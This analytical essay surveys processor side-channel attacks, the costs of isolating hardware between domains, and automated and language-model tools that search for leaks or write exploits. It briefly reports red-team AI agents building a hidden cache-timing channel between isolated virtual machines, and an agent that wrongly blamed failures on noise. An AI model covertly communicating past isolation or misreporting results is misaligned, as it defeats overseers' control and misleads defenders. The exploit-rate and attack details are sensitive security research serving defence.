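One instruction in LoongArch, the instruction set of the Chinese processor maker Loongson, loads a 32-bit number into a 64-bit register, and the manual leaves the other 32 bits undefined. Researchers at the CISPA center in Germany found that those bits can contain data left in the L1 cache by other programs, the kernel or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). According to a Russian account of their paper, *В процессорах Loongson для Linux-систем обнаружили аппаратную утечку данных из L1-кеша* (2026), as many as 28 bytes leak at a time with the processor's widest registers. The attacker does not need a clock or speculative execution, because the secret arrives directly in a register. The researchers therefore classify the leak as an error in the processor's documented behavior rather than a side channel.

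The attack leaked an average of 315.8 megabytes per second in the laboratory. The rate fell to 6.2 megabytes per second when the system had to switch between processes, but that rate is still enough to copy a gigabyte in under three minutes. The group recovered a disk-encryption key from the kernel.

Loongson and outside accounts disagree about whether software can fix the flaw. TechWeb's *龙芯中科发布安全声明* (2026) reports Loongson's position that the risk is low to medium, that a small amount of leftover data leaks, and that software patches remove the problem completely. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) describes software mitigation as infeasible. Much of the disagreement probably comes from simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets threads run on the same core at the same time. The kernel can fill the cache with harmless data before it returns to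 an ordinary program, which slowed the researchers' tests by at most 1.4 percent. That works if programs take turns on a core, but a thread running alongside the attacker keeps putting new secrets in the cache. Owners of the 3A6000, which has two threads per core, therefore also have to turn SMT off. Loongson has corrected the flaw in newly made 3A6000 and 3C6000 chips.

The L1 data cache is one of the first shared resources security engineers list, and memory protection is supposed to stop one program from reading another's data in it. I count LoongLeak as a case of faulty separation. An operating system that already flushed the L1 cache between domains, with SMT off, would have stopped the attack between those domains even if nobody knew about the instruction it uses.

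#### Branch Target Reuse and SKYFALL

Kovacs reports that Branch Target Reuse, the September attack on just-in-time compilers, also affects language runtimes and the operating system kernel. According to Wykop's *Nowy atak na procesory Intela, AMD i Arm. Wykorzystuje przewidywanie skoków*, the processor keeps a record of where old code branched to even after a program deletes that code. If the program puts new code in the same place, execution may briefly start from the wrong point in it. Every processor the researchers tested was vulnerable, and they could extract a password hash in a few minutes.

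This attack is hard to classify. The old and new code belong to the same program, so mechanisms that keep different programs' predictions apart don't help. But Intel and AMD processors have a command that clears predictions, and software could in principle run it when it deletes code. I count the attack as a case of faulty separation, though there is a good case for counting it as no separation.

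*SKYFALL*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, builds on the Transient Scheduler Attacks. It reports that AMD's chips speed up cache lookups with a short hash, which they compute for physical and internal addresses as well as the program-level addresses used in the earlier attacks. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes the other part of the problem. If the host makes a confidential virtual machine fail to start, the processor has already cached part of the machine's saved state and skips the usual cleanup, so the host can read what is left.

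The researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine, whose kernel they had altered to pause while the key was in a register. They also recovered decrypted microcode patches. AMD's microcode fix is dated August 12, and the company planned to give server makers the firmware in November. SKYFALL is mainly a case of faulty separation, because the cleanup introduced for the earlier attacks didn't cover every way out of a virtual machine. The physical-address hashes were arguably an unlisted resource.

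### What the proportions favor

| Attack | Shared hardware | Boundary crossed | Result | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch Privilege Injection | Branch predictor | Program to kernel | 5.6 kilobytes per second | Faulty separation |
| VMScape | Branch predictor | Virtual machine to host | 32 bytes per second | Faulty separation |
| Transient Scheduler Attacks | L1 data cache, recent writes | Between virtual machines; program to kernel | One chosen bit at a time | Unlisted resource |
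| Microcode misprediction | Hidden branches inside instructions | Software to the processor's internal state | Contents of an internal buffer | Unlisted resource |
| Self-modifying code (SMaCk) | L1 instruction cache | Between threads on a core | RSA key | No separation |
| Spectre on RISC-V | Branch predictors | Program to kernel | 338 bytes per second | No separation |
| TONTOU | Branch predictor | Program to kernel | About 5 bytes per second | Faulty separation |
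| LoongLeak | L1 data cache | Program to other programs, kernel and hypervisor | 6.2 megabytes per second between processes | Faulty separation |
| Branch Target Reuse | Branch predictor | Untrusted code to the software that compiles it | Password hash in minutes | Faulty separation |
| SKYFALL | L1 data cache and its lookup hash | Host to confidential virtual machine | Register values, disk-encryption key | Faulty separation |

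Six of the ten attacks are faulty separations, two are cases of no separation, and two are unlisted resources, though several could be classified differently. Counting TSA and the microcode attack as faulty separations would leave no unlisted resources, while counting LoongLeak and SKYFALL as unlisted resources would raise the number to four. Under any of these classifications, at least six attacks exploited hardware that researchers already knew programs shared. Five used the branch predictor, and four used an L1 cache.

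This evidence supports the one-chip claim's description of the hardware. Attackers have not needed a new shared resource each year, and some newly named attacks, such as SMaCk, would have failed if the defender had separated an old one. The evidence gives much less support to the claim's practical side. Being able to list a resource and having a mechanism to separate it did not produce working separation on the chips people bought. *Branch Privilege Injection*, TONTOU and SKYFALL all got past defenses that engineers had designed specifically for the earlier attack on the same hardware.

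The record also supports one version of the successive-chips claim. New openings kept appearing, although few came from new shared state. Manufacturers redesign the branch predictor and its protection from one generation to the next, and each redesign can get the separation wrong. In the TONTOU experiments, for example, an Intel defense held on one generation and failed on another. *SpecIBT* (2026) names implementation mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and speed, and unclear or optimistic assumptions about the attacker as the usual reasons that Spectre defenses fail. All of these can recur on a chip with no new optimization.

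Perfectly separating the predictor between domains would not have stopped every attack of this type. Another team showed in 2025 that the kernel's own branches can train the predictor in ways an attacker can exploit, so nothing from the attacker's predictor entries has to cross the boundary. The secret still has to get out, usually through a cache, but dividing the caches between domains may not stop it. The Linux kernel runs on the attacker's behalf and can reach nearly all of the machine's memory, so it could read another program's secret and leave the trace in the attacker's own part of the cache. Preventing this means keeping other domains' secrets out of the kernel's reach, as Chrome did with the processes that display web pages.

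### What the sample cannot show

Two of the ten attacks involved unlisted resources. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. They are not a random sample, because researchers choose where to look. Branch predictors are well documented, there are good tools for studying them, and new attacks on them get attention. Unlisted resources are harder to find, so they probably account for a smaller share of known attacks than of the leaks that exist.

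Oleksenko and colleagues provide a small check on this. They tested errors in memory access and division, as well as privileged instructions, but not attacks that train the predictor across domains. Their search started elsewhere and found a different mixture of leaks. Of the four new ones, none was in the branch predictor and two involved unlisted resources.

The record of attacks also depends on which chips researchers study. De Oliveira and Dutra note in *µVM A microarchitectural Intermediate Language for Speculative Execution Testing* that research on Spectre's branch-target attacks is biased toward x86 machines running Linux. Until 2026, nobody had published a complete Spectre attack on a commercial RISC-V chip, but when a group tested all the out-of-order RISC-V processors on sale, every one was vulnerable. The lack of published attacks on a chip is therefore weak evidence that the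 chip is safe, particularly if few people own one.

Defenses attract attacks as well. Each one is a specific public claim that researchers can try to disprove, and a paper that disproves it leads to another patch. The Transient Scheduler Attacks led to fixes in 2025 and to SKYFALL in 2026. If researchers spend their time testing the newest defenses, one would expect a large share of faulty separations even if most defenses work. Defenses that hold up rarely become the subject of a paper, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the attacks alone. Oleksenko and colleagues did find that the fixes Intel recommended for MDS and Foreshadow, and the current Linux fix for the division leak, all worked in their tests.

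Publication also lags behind discovery. AMD learned of the Transient Scheduler Attacks in June 2024, 13 months before the public did. Loongson learned of LoongLeak in July 2025 and asked the researchers to keep it secret for a year. The attacks published by late 2026 therefore partly reflect what people had found by 2025, and manufacturers may already know about others.

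## What isolation costs and who pays for it

Engineers can separate many shared resources but often have not, perhaps because separation would make processors too slow. Hertogh, in a Leiden University thesis written a few years after Spectre, argues that a fundamental hardware fix would require a complete redesign of processors and would probably slow them severely. How much a fix slows a processor depends on what it removes.

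Removing an optimization makes a processor wait wherever it used to guess. If the processor keeps the optimization but stops domains from sharing its state, it can still guess, though each domain has less room for its own records and may start with none after a switch. Mcilroy and colleagues nearly removed speculation by putting a barrier at every branch, and a JavaScript benchmark took 2.8 times as long. Time protection in seL4 left speculation on, gave programs half of the cache colors, and slowed them by an average of 3.4 percent on Haswell.

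Some optimizations add little speed. Turning off the M3's value predictor and data memory-dependent prefetcher slowed Safari by 4.5 percent, a small loss compared with that from the barriers. Hertogh's warning is therefore plausible for speculation past branches, but much less so for the newest predictors.

### The price of patches

Most of the measured costs come from patches to chips that people already owned.

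| Processor | What the measurement compares | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon E3-1280 v5 (2015) | Default patches against none, early 2020 | 23% |
| Intel Xeon E3-1275 v6 (2017) | Default patches against none, early 2020 | 21% |
| Intel Xeon Platinum 8280 (2019) | Default patches against none, early 2020 | 5% |
| Most affected Intel chips, 2018–2024 | Fix for Branch Privilege Injection, 2025 | 1–2% |
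| Intel Rocket Lake (2021) | Fix for Branch Privilege Injection, 2025 | 8.3% |
| Intel Meteor Lake (2023) | Linux two years after launch against Linux at launch | 7% |

The Xeon figures come from Phoronix's *Looking At The Linux Performance Two Years After Spectre / Meltdown Mitigations*. They average server benchmarks that the patches affect, so they overstate the slowdown on ordinary work. The newest Xeon tested lost much less performance because Intel had built some of the defenses into the hardware. But those defenses included the branch predictor mode that researchers bypassed in 2022, so part of the improvement came from incomplete isolation.

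Notebookcheck's *Spectre CPU vulnerability yet again discovered in 2018-2024 Intel CPUs* gives the figures for Branch Privilege Injection. The 7 percent figure for Meteor Lake is the most recent and the hardest to interpret, since two years of changes to Linux and its compilers could also have slowed the chip. According to *The Surprising Spectre BHI Mitigation Performance Impact On Meteor Lake*, a summary of Phoronix's follow-up tests, the defense against attacks that manipulate the record of recent branches measurably slowed a number of workloads. That defense does not account for the whole 7 percent.

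### Restricting speculation only where it leaks

A barrier at every branch blocks far more than it needs to. A typical Spectre attack reads a secret transiently and then uses it to choose another address, so hardware could allow the first read and delay only the second. Suppose a check takes 250 cycles because it needs a number from main memory, and two reads follow it. One reads from the L1 cache, which takes 3 cycles, and the other reads from main memory, which takes 250. The table shows how many cycles pass before the check and both reads are complete.

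| Where the slow read's address comes from | Full speculation | No reads until the check finishes | Only address-dependent reads wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| The result of the fast read | 253 | 503 | 500 |

A program that works through a table at addresses known in advance doesn't slow down. A program that follows one pointer to the next can take almost twice as long, because the processor can't use each loaded value as an address until a check finishes, in case the value is a secret the program shouldn't have read. The average slowdown therefore depends heavily on which programs the designers test.

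*Citadel* (2023) is a design for programs that handle secrets, are not written in constant time, and share some memory with other programs. It lets the hardware reveal only the shared-memory accesses the program would make if it ran one instruction at a time, in order. The processor can then speculate on the program's private memory as long as other programs can't observe the effects. The programmer still has to make sure that the in-order accesses to shared memory don't depend on secrets.

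### One instruction to flush a core

Flushing leaves the processor's optimizations in place, so the performance loss comes from the time the flush takes and the slower execution just after it. Existing instruction sets make flushing slower than it has to be. On 64-bit Arm chips, for example, the operating system has to loop through the data cache and flush it line by line.

In *SIMF*, Li, Hopkins and Parameswaran (2020) added a single instruction to Rocket, a simple in-order RISC-V core, and ran the design on a reprogrammable chip. The instruction writes modified data back to the next level of memory, then clears the L1 caches, the TLBs and the branch predictors together. With a full data cache, it took about 16,000 cycles. An Arm Cortex-A53 took about 91,300 cycles to flush its L1 caches alone, and Ge and colleagues' Haswell chip took 91,800. These are different machines, so the comparison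 is rough. The extra hardware increased the core's logic by 1.9 percent and its flip-flops by 3 percent, or by 6.7 and 14.8 percent if the instruction also cleared the registers. The maximum clock speed fell from 195 to 187 MHz. If the same thing happened on a commercial chip, the loss would affect every program.

The slowdown from flushing depends more on how often the system flushes than on how long each flush takes. Li and colleagues ran MiBench, a set of small programs typical of embedded devices, and flushed once during each program. The average slowdown was 0.76 percent, close to the 0.58 percent from making an empty request to the kernel. When they flushed on every entry to the kernel, the average rose to 17.5 percent, and a text-search program, which calls the kernel often, slowed by about 70 percent.

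Applying the measured flush times to a 3 GHz core shows the same effect. The table gives the share of the core's time spent flushing.

| Flushes per second | Flush of 91,800 cycles | Flush of 16,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 30.6% | 5.3% |

Either flush would barely slow a server that switches between customers a hundred times a second. A system that treats every kernel call as a change of domain needs the faster flush, and even that may be too slow. Like the Basic Flush version of fence.t, the instruction clears a list of known parts, and Rocket has no prefetcher. Li and colleagues tested the instruction's security only with a prime-and-probe attack on the L1 data cache, which it stopped.

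### Cloud providers and whole cores

Cloud providers can avoid most flushing by giving each customer whole cores. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes how Amazon does this for its virtual machines. A standard virtual machine keeps the same cores for its whole life on a server, and the two threads of a core always belong to the same customer. Customers never share pages of memory. Amazon also moves network and storage work onto separate hardware, so customers' traffic doesn't pass through the main processor's caches.

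Amazon offers cheaper "burstable" virtual machines to customers who need little processor time. These customers take turns on a core, and the hypervisor flushes the core's state between them. The discount reflects the value of sharing a core, which few other prices do.

Some of the smaller machines still share a last-level cache. AWS describes the cache's lines as shared "non-simultaneously", meaning that each line holds only one customer's data at a time. That is enough sharing for prime-and-probe, which depends on one program's data pushing out another's. A customer can avoid this by renting a machine large enough to fill all the cores that use one last-level cache, which on a typical two-processor Intel server is half the largest size. AWS's account leaves out contention on the interconnect and in main memory. AWS concludes that the design removes shared access to the resources these attacks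 require, which is true for attacks on the core but not for those on the last-level cache.

The hypervisor may also run on a customer's cores. Castes and Baumann (2024) propose "core gapping" for confidential virtual machines, in which the hypervisor never runs on the same core as the customer. Their Arm prototype performed about as well as ordinary virtual machines, and some programs that mostly compute ran faster because nothing disturbed their caches. Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2023), in *Core slicing*, would go further and give each customer a fixed slice of the machine's cores and memory. These designs slow programs little, but the provider can no longer lend a customer's idle cores to someone else.

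### Microsoft's attempt to separate the rest of the chip

Microsoft's *Preventing side-channels in the cloud* describes a similar policy for Azure. The hypervisor schedules one customer at a time on a core, flushes the core's state, and cannot access other customers' memory while serving one customer. Microsoft says this protects customers against "currently practical" attacks, and it expects more attacks to become practical. It cites attacks on cache-coherence directories, which track the cores that hold copies of each cache line, and on data memory-dependent prefetchers.

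*Principled Microarchitectural Isolation on Cloud CPUs* describes Marghera, a Microsoft research system for isolating cloud customers from one another. For each model of processor, the researchers write an isolation contract, which lists ways of dividing threads and memory so that no information leaks through shared hardware. They wrote one for the AMD EPYC 7543P, a server chip with 32 cores on eight small pieces of silicon called chiplets. Each chiplet has its own last-level cache, so customers on different chiplets share no cache. They would still share directories and memory banks, so Marghera divides these by choosing which memory addresses each customer gets.

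The slowdown was under 2 percent when each customer had whole chiplets and a nearby memory channel, and at most 4 percent when the system instead divided memory by color in 2-megabyte pages. These pages are too large for ordinary cache coloring, but they work here because the caches are already separate and the remaining structures use higher bits of the address.

These results are strong evidence that separating much more than the core need not make programs slow, but they cover only the leaks that the researchers identified on one chip. The researchers had to work out by experiment how AMD's hardware assigns addresses, and Microsoft calls that approach incomplete and unsuited to a cloud with many kinds of processor. It is working with manufacturers so that future chips come with isolation contracts.

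The percentages also measure how much a running program slows down, so they leave out cores that sit idle because a customer needs only part of a chiplet.

### One customer per machine

Dedicating a whole machine to each domain closes every channel through hardware inside that machine, including the interconnect, memory controllers and power budget, without requiring a complete list of those channels. Amazon sells dedicated machines. Varadarajan, Ristenpart and Swift (2014) call dedicated hardware the straightforward solution, though a less efficient one.

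Suppose that a provider has 32-core servers, each with eight chiplets of four cores. Fifty customers need 2 cores, twenty need 8 and ten need 20, so the total demand is 460 cores. (The figures are illustrative.)

| What each customer gets to itself | Servers needed | Cores in use |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cores | 15 | 96% |
| Whole chiplets | 18 | 80% |
| A whole server | 80 | 18% |

Giving each customer whole chiplets takes a fifth more servers than giving them whole cores, which costs more than the 2 percent slowdown. Giving them whole servers takes more than five times as many. The provider could buy smaller servers, but each one needs its own power supply, network connection and memory. Most of the cost falls on small customers, since the ten largest already fill most of a server. The calculation assumes that customers are always busy. If they are often idle, the gap widens, because a provider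 that shares cores can sell the same core several times over.

Providers can also isolate customers partially. Varadarajan and colleagues studied "soft isolation", which guarantees each virtual machine a minimum time on a core before another can interrupt it, so an attacker gets fewer chances to observe the victim's traces. *Stratus* proposes a cloud where customers specify how much isolation they want and the provider accounts for it with "isolation credits". It treats lower utilization as the main cost and finds that isolation also improves performance because neighboring workloads stop interfering.

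Even on a dedicated machine, an attacker can learn from how long the victim takes to answer requests. The attack on the PIN check, Hertzbleed and the silent-store attack all rely on this. *μRL* (2025) names NetSpectre as the first remote variant of Spectre, in which the attacker sends network requests to the victim's machine and runs no code on it. The defenses here are constant-time code and padded replies.

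A single customer can also contain many domains. A company that rents a whole server may run a website for a million users on it, and those users' data share its caches. The provider has to reset each machine fully between customers, although the reset can take minutes because it happens only once per rental. Customers may also share network links outside the machine, and one may be able to detect another's traffic through delays on those links.

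### Why buyers and manufacturers settle for less

*This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) traces the idea that programs can leak information through shared hardware to a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson. Manufacturers have had half a century to offer processors that keep programs separate, but their customers have rarely been able to tell whether a processor does this.

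Reviewers can measure a processor's speed in an afternoon, but no benchmark shows whether a reset clears every predictor, and an omission may stay hidden for years. A manufacturer that uses chip area for separation therefore loses sales to faster rivals in exchange for a benefit that buyers can't check. Reviewers tested Meteor Lake in December 2023, before owners received the patches that made it slower and better protected, so the launch-day comparisons didn't include the slowdown.

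Manufacturers can be wrong about their own products too. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that AMD had said its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to the two main Transient Scheduler Attacks. In 2026 AMD corrected this and reported a third flaw, which affects data in the L1 cache. A customer who had chosen Zen 5 partly because of the earlier statement had no way to check it.

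Many people also share the work of repair. Google had already protected its customers' virtual machines from one another, but inside each machine the customer has to install a patch, wait for Google to update the processor information the machine receives, and then stop and restart the machine. The Hacker News notes that Google did not say how customers could tell when the update had arrived. As of November 12, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had fixed the new flaw only in its unstable branch.

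Manufacturers have a reasonable case for caution. AMD rates the complexity of all three attacks as high, and neither AMD nor Google reported that anyone had used them. AMD warns that the fix may reduce performance and advises administrators to weigh the risk to their systems. For a company with 100,000 busy servers, a patch that cuts performance by 2 percent means buying about 2,000 more. If the servers run only the company's own programs, the patch may have no security benefit. Zhou and colleagues report that Intel believes side channels can't be eliminated. If so, it would be sensible to fix the dangerous ones and accept the rest. Detailed documentation would also show competitors how a chip works.

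An attack that is impractical today may become practical during the ten years a processor stays in use. The leak that researchers demonstrated on Cloudflare's servers became 360 times as fast between 2021 and 2026. The lack of known exploitation is also weak evidence of safety, because a program that only times its own reads leaves few traces. Accepting the risk is easier to defend when the person who decides also bears it, as an administrator does when turning off a patch on a private machine. A manufacturer that leaves out a reset passes the risk to its customers' customers, who seldom know which chip holds their data.

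Large cloud providers are in the best position to change this. They buy processors in great numbers, lose money on every idle core, and have customers who worry about attacks from others on the same machine. Amazon's Graviton processors run one thread per core, so programs can't share a core through SMT. If Microsoft persuades manufacturers to include isolation contracts with their chips, buyers could compare chips by their contracts as well as their speed, and manufacturers could still keep the rest of the design secret.

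## What a far more capable attacker would change

One argument for leaving small leaks open is that few people have the skill and patience to exploit them. A far more capable attacker would weaken that argument by finding shared hardware that defenders overlooked and getting more out of the leaks they chose to tolerate. But the hardware of a chip already in service is fixed, and it sets limits that skill can't raise.

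### What skill can extract from a fixed chip

Suppose a victim's secret bit delays an attacker's read by 1 cycle, and other activity on the machine makes the readings vary with a standard deviation of 50 cycles. Averaging *n* readings reduces the error to 50/√*n*. To get the bit right about 98 percent of the time, the attacker needs an error of a quarter of a cycle, which takes (50 × 4)² = 40,000 readings. A better attacker might measure the background activity separately and subtract its effect, even though that measurement contains no information about the secret. If this reduces the remaining variation to 5 cycles, 400 readings are enough, which makes the attack 100 times faster.

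Attackers can also combine weak signals. If several channels have independent noise, together they can carry up to the sum of what each can carry, so twenty channels that can each leak 0.005 bits per second can together leak up to 0.1. When the noise is correlated, as in the background example, the total can exceed the sum. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) pooled readings that the iPhone's operating system gives to any app. Such readings often reveal little individually, but together they were enough to identify which of 100 apps was open with 98.1 percent accuracy, and which of 100 websites with 96.7 percent.

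None of this works if the hardware is completely separated. Let *X* be the secret, *Y* everything the attacker observes through every channel, and *Z* whatever the attacker computes from *Y*. Then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. A cleverer attacker can choose better programs to run, which changes *Y*, and better calculations, which change *Z*. If separation makes *Y* independent of the secret whatever program the attacker runs, *I*(*X*; *Y*) is zero and so is *I*(*X*; *Z*). In the averaging example, the delay would be 0 cycles instead of 1, and no number of readings would reveal the bit.

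### How much a bounded leak lets out

Some leaks can be limited but not closed. Suppose one domain can learn only whether a single event happened in another domain during each ten-second turn. That is one bit per turn, or 0.1 bits per second. At this rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 43 minutes, and a terabyte would take about 2.5 million years.

The table applies the same arithmetic to some measured rates. The figure for Amazon's cloud comes from *Osiris* (Weber, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021), which sent data between virtual machines.

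| Rate in bits per second | Where researchers measured it | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Illustration | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 12 | Cloudflare's Workers service | 21 seconds | 21,000 years |
| 95.2 | Between virtual machines on Amazon's cloud | 2.7 seconds | 2,700 years |
| 44,800 | Branch Privilege Injection on an Intel chip | 6 milliseconds | 5.7 years |
| 3.35 million | Intel's ring interconnect | Under 0.1 milliseconds | 28 days |

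A slow leak can therefore be harmless for bulk data and disastrous for keys. An attacker who can copy the encrypted terabyte another way needs only the key to read it. A defender who can't close the leak can change keys often. If a key lasts ten minutes, at most 60 of its 256 bits escape, and nobody could guess the other 196. Changing keys doesn't help with a secret that has to last for years, and an attacker can work out some secrets from only part of their bits. In the *GoFetch* attack on RSA, 560 of a prime's 1,024 bits were enough to calculate the rest.

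The arithmetic also holds only if 0.1 is a limit on the hardware, not just the best rate anyone has reached. A defender who treated the 2021 rate of the Cloudflare leak as the limit would have been wrong by a factor of 360 by 2026. A true limit has to come from counting the outcomes an observer could distinguish, as in the ten-second example, rather than from watching how well current attackers do.

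### Searching a chip without understanding it

Researchers had automated much of the search for leaks before language models could help. In *ABSynthe*, Gras, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) treated the processor as a black box. On two Intel chips and one from AMD, they ran each x86 instruction on one thread of a core while timing every instruction on the core's other thread. They divided each time by how long the same instruction took alongside a no-op. A ratio above 1 meant the two instructions were competing for a shared resource.

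Security researchers already knew that threads compete for execution ports, the slots through which a core sends work to its arithmetic circuits. The measurements also showed that some instructions using the same ports did not slow each other down, while some using different ports did. Each instruction generally had its own pattern of interference, and the patterns differed between the two Intel chips. The group couldn't trace some of the interference to any one component.

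To attack a particular program, the group searched for the mixture of instructions that best revealed the program's secret-dependent branches. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps varying the best candidates found so far. A neural network then extracted the key from the timings. On one machine, this recovered a full 256-bit key for the EdDSA signature scheme from a single recording every time. Competing for several components at once worked better than competing for one.

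An attacker can evidently use a shared resource without knowing what it is, while a defender who separates resources one by one has to identify each of them. But core scheduling would stop all of these attacks, including those that use resources nobody has identified.

Weber and colleagues looked for cases where one instruction affects how long a later one takes. Each test ran three instructions: one that might put some hidden state into a fixed condition, one that might change that state, and one that they timed. They ran every combination with and without the second instruction and compared the times. In more than 500 hours of testing on five Intel and AMD chips, they found several known side channels and four new ones.

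One of the new channels used the instruction that gets a random number from the processor. It carried data between cores without using caches or main memory, and it reached 95.2 bits per second on Amazon's cloud. Giving each customer whole cores doesn't stop it. An engineer listing the shared parts of a chip could easily leave out the random-number generator, so I count it as an unlisted resource. The new channels also evaded detectors that monitor the processor's event counters, which is a reason to doubt that detection would stop a skilled attacker.

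The search was crude. It allowed only one instruction per step, so it could not find prime-and-probe, and it could find only five of the 12 known side channels that the group used for comparison.

*Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) tested finished Intel chips against leakage contracts. The researchers ran random programs on pairs of inputs that the contract treated as the same, then looked for differences in the cache. The first contract allowed no leaks from speculation, and a patched Skylake chip violated it within minutes through the leak that Spectre variant 1 exploits. The researchers then changed the contract to permit that leak so that the search would find others. With the defense against variant 4 turned off, the search found variant 4. When they permitted that too, it found a new, minor variant.

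The search took less than two hours on average to find each of four known kinds of leak. It was this fast because a leak usually shows up in many different programs, and the tester needs to find only one of them.

Oleksenko and colleagues found the Transient Scheduler Attacks with an extension of Revizor that runs random code in more than one domain. They tested six Intel and AMD chips for a total of 88 machine-days, using almost 30 million programs. The tests found four new leaks, or one for every 22 machine-days, and all six known leaks that the setup could reveal, with only two false alarms. When they later repeated the successful searches with new random programs, most took less than an hour, but 4 percent missed the leak.

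These are small amounts of computing. With a thousand machines, an attacker could in principle repeat the whole campaign in about two hours. The difficult parts were choosing what to vary and working out what a strange result meant, and a more capable attacker could do much better at both. The tests did not cover self-modifying code, so they could not have found the effect behind *SMaCk*. They also left out memory shared between domains. On an older AMD chip, the group saw two further violations that AMD couldn't reproduce, and did not investigate them further.

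### What language models have added

Three research groups published systems in 2026 that use language models for parts of this work. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to investigate how a processor behaves. One agent designs an experiment, a second reviews it, a third writes the test program, a fourth diagnoses failures and a fifth interprets the measurements. The researchers wrote 26 questions about properties that matter for Spectre attacks, such as how many return addresses a predictor stores, whether its records remain after the processor switches programs, and whether software can clear them.

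On the C910, a commercial RISC-V processor, the researchers could check 16 of the system's answers against public information. The system was right in 81.3 percent of attempts and answered 15 of the 16 questions correctly at least once in five tries. On a simulated processor whose settings the researchers hid from it, it was right in 83 percent of attempts and answered all 20 checkable questions correctly at least once. In testing, the agents had sometimes settled on an explanation without the controls needed to rule out others, so the researchers made the system record its predictions before each experiment and run more tests if the results fitted more than one answer.

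An error rate of nearly 20% matters much more to a defender than to an attacker. An attacker can check a doubtful answer by trying the attack, and loses only some time if it fails. A defender who wrongly believes that software can clear a predictor leaves a channel open and may never find out.

In *uGen*, Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could write working versions of two well-known attacks, Spectre's first variant and prime-and-probe. The models nearly always failed without help. The researchers then identified the steps each model got wrong and built a system that supplies written guidance on those steps, runs the code on real hardware and has a second agent review the result. The table gives success rates over ten attempts on an AMD chip.

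| Model | Spectre, unaided | Spectre, with guidance | Prime-and-probe, unaided | Prime-and-probe, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 60% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0% | 70% | 0% | 80% |

A successful run cost between about $1 and $3 and took four to seven minutes. A Spectre attack had to recover only half of the secret to count as a success, and human experts had to correct some of the guidance. When a single agent worked without guidance on an Arm chip, it often blamed its failures on noise or the chip's defenses and stopped. A person who trusted such an agent would conclude that a vulnerable chip was safe.

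The three models date from 2024 and 2025, so their failures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Their successes are more informative, because adapting a known attack to a new chip used to take an expert, and even these older models could do it for a few dollars once somebody had written down what they were missing.

Xu and colleagues came closest to discovery. They had a language model read Apple's system documentation and propose measurements that might reveal what a user was doing, then checked that an ordinary app could take each one and that it carried a signal. This produced 39 previously unreported measurements. Even without any of the channels from earlier studies, the attack identified the open app with 95 percent accuracy. But the researchers deliberately excluded attacks that measure the processor's hidden state directly, so these leaks are in the operating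 system's own reports.

Nobody appears to have published a case of an AI system finding a new kind of microarchitectural channel by itself. The closest is *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026), which describes agents in security tests that communicated between separate virtual machines through cache timing. Researchers had already shown that this was possible.

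The lack of a published case may reflect what people have used the models to look for. The models' results in software are already strong. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains that an unreleased model built, including one that runs an attacker's code on a Linux machine without any action by its user. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code behind most server firmware, and warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

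Such flaws also limit the benefit of closing side channels. An attacker who takes over the kernel can read other programs' memory directly, without timing anything. Time protection helps against a very capable attacker only if the software that enforces it is also sound.

### Searching before a chip is made

Chip designers can use the same tools, and they don't have to infer hidden state from timings as an outsider does, because they can simulate the chip and read every register on every cycle. They can also fix a leak before the chip is sold. Gras and colleagues suggested that their system might serve mainly as a regression test, which engineers run after each change to check that nothing has gone wrong. Oleksenko and colleagues hope that their tool will let manufacturers test isolation during design instead of patching it afterwards.

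Researchers have begun to use AI in this work. Lyu and colleagues list several systems that apply language models to hardware designs. One, MARC, searches a chip's source code and documentation for vulnerabilities and tries to confirm them. Another, LASSO, writes security properties for a formal verification tool to check, then improves them based on the tool's responses.

An unreliable language model can still be useful for writing proofs, because a checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. A model could make a thousand bad attempts at one of the seL4 project's 685 broken proofs without harming the final result. But the checker doesn't test whether the property being proved rules out every leak. If a model wrote the property "the cache contents never depend on the secret", the checker could confirm it for a chip whose multiplier takes longer for some secrets, and that chip would still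 leak. People would have to read the properties very carefully, though these are much shorter than the proofs.

AI cannot supply the missing facts about commercial processors either, because outsiders cannot write a proof that covers a design Intel or AMD keeps secret.

A manufacturer tests a design with the tools available when it goes into production, but attackers may then examine the finished chip for ten years with better ones. Microcode updates can repair some of the flaws they find. A theorem proved about a design in 2026, by contrast, will still hold in 2036 if its assumptions are true of the chip.

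The use of AI in chip design gives some support to the claim about successive chips. Lyu and colleagues also mention Agentic Architect, a system that uses agents to optimize microarchitectures. If such systems make optimizations easier to invent, new shared state could appear faster, and designers would need to check it just as fast.

### Whether isolation has to fail

One argument from the attacks since 2018 is that an attacker far beyond human ability will always find a way through. Widely used processors have repeatedly leaked, and researchers running random programs found four new leaks in 88 machine-days. The argument is strong for the commercial processors of 2026, because their makers have not shown that the separation is complete and the attacks show that it often isn't.

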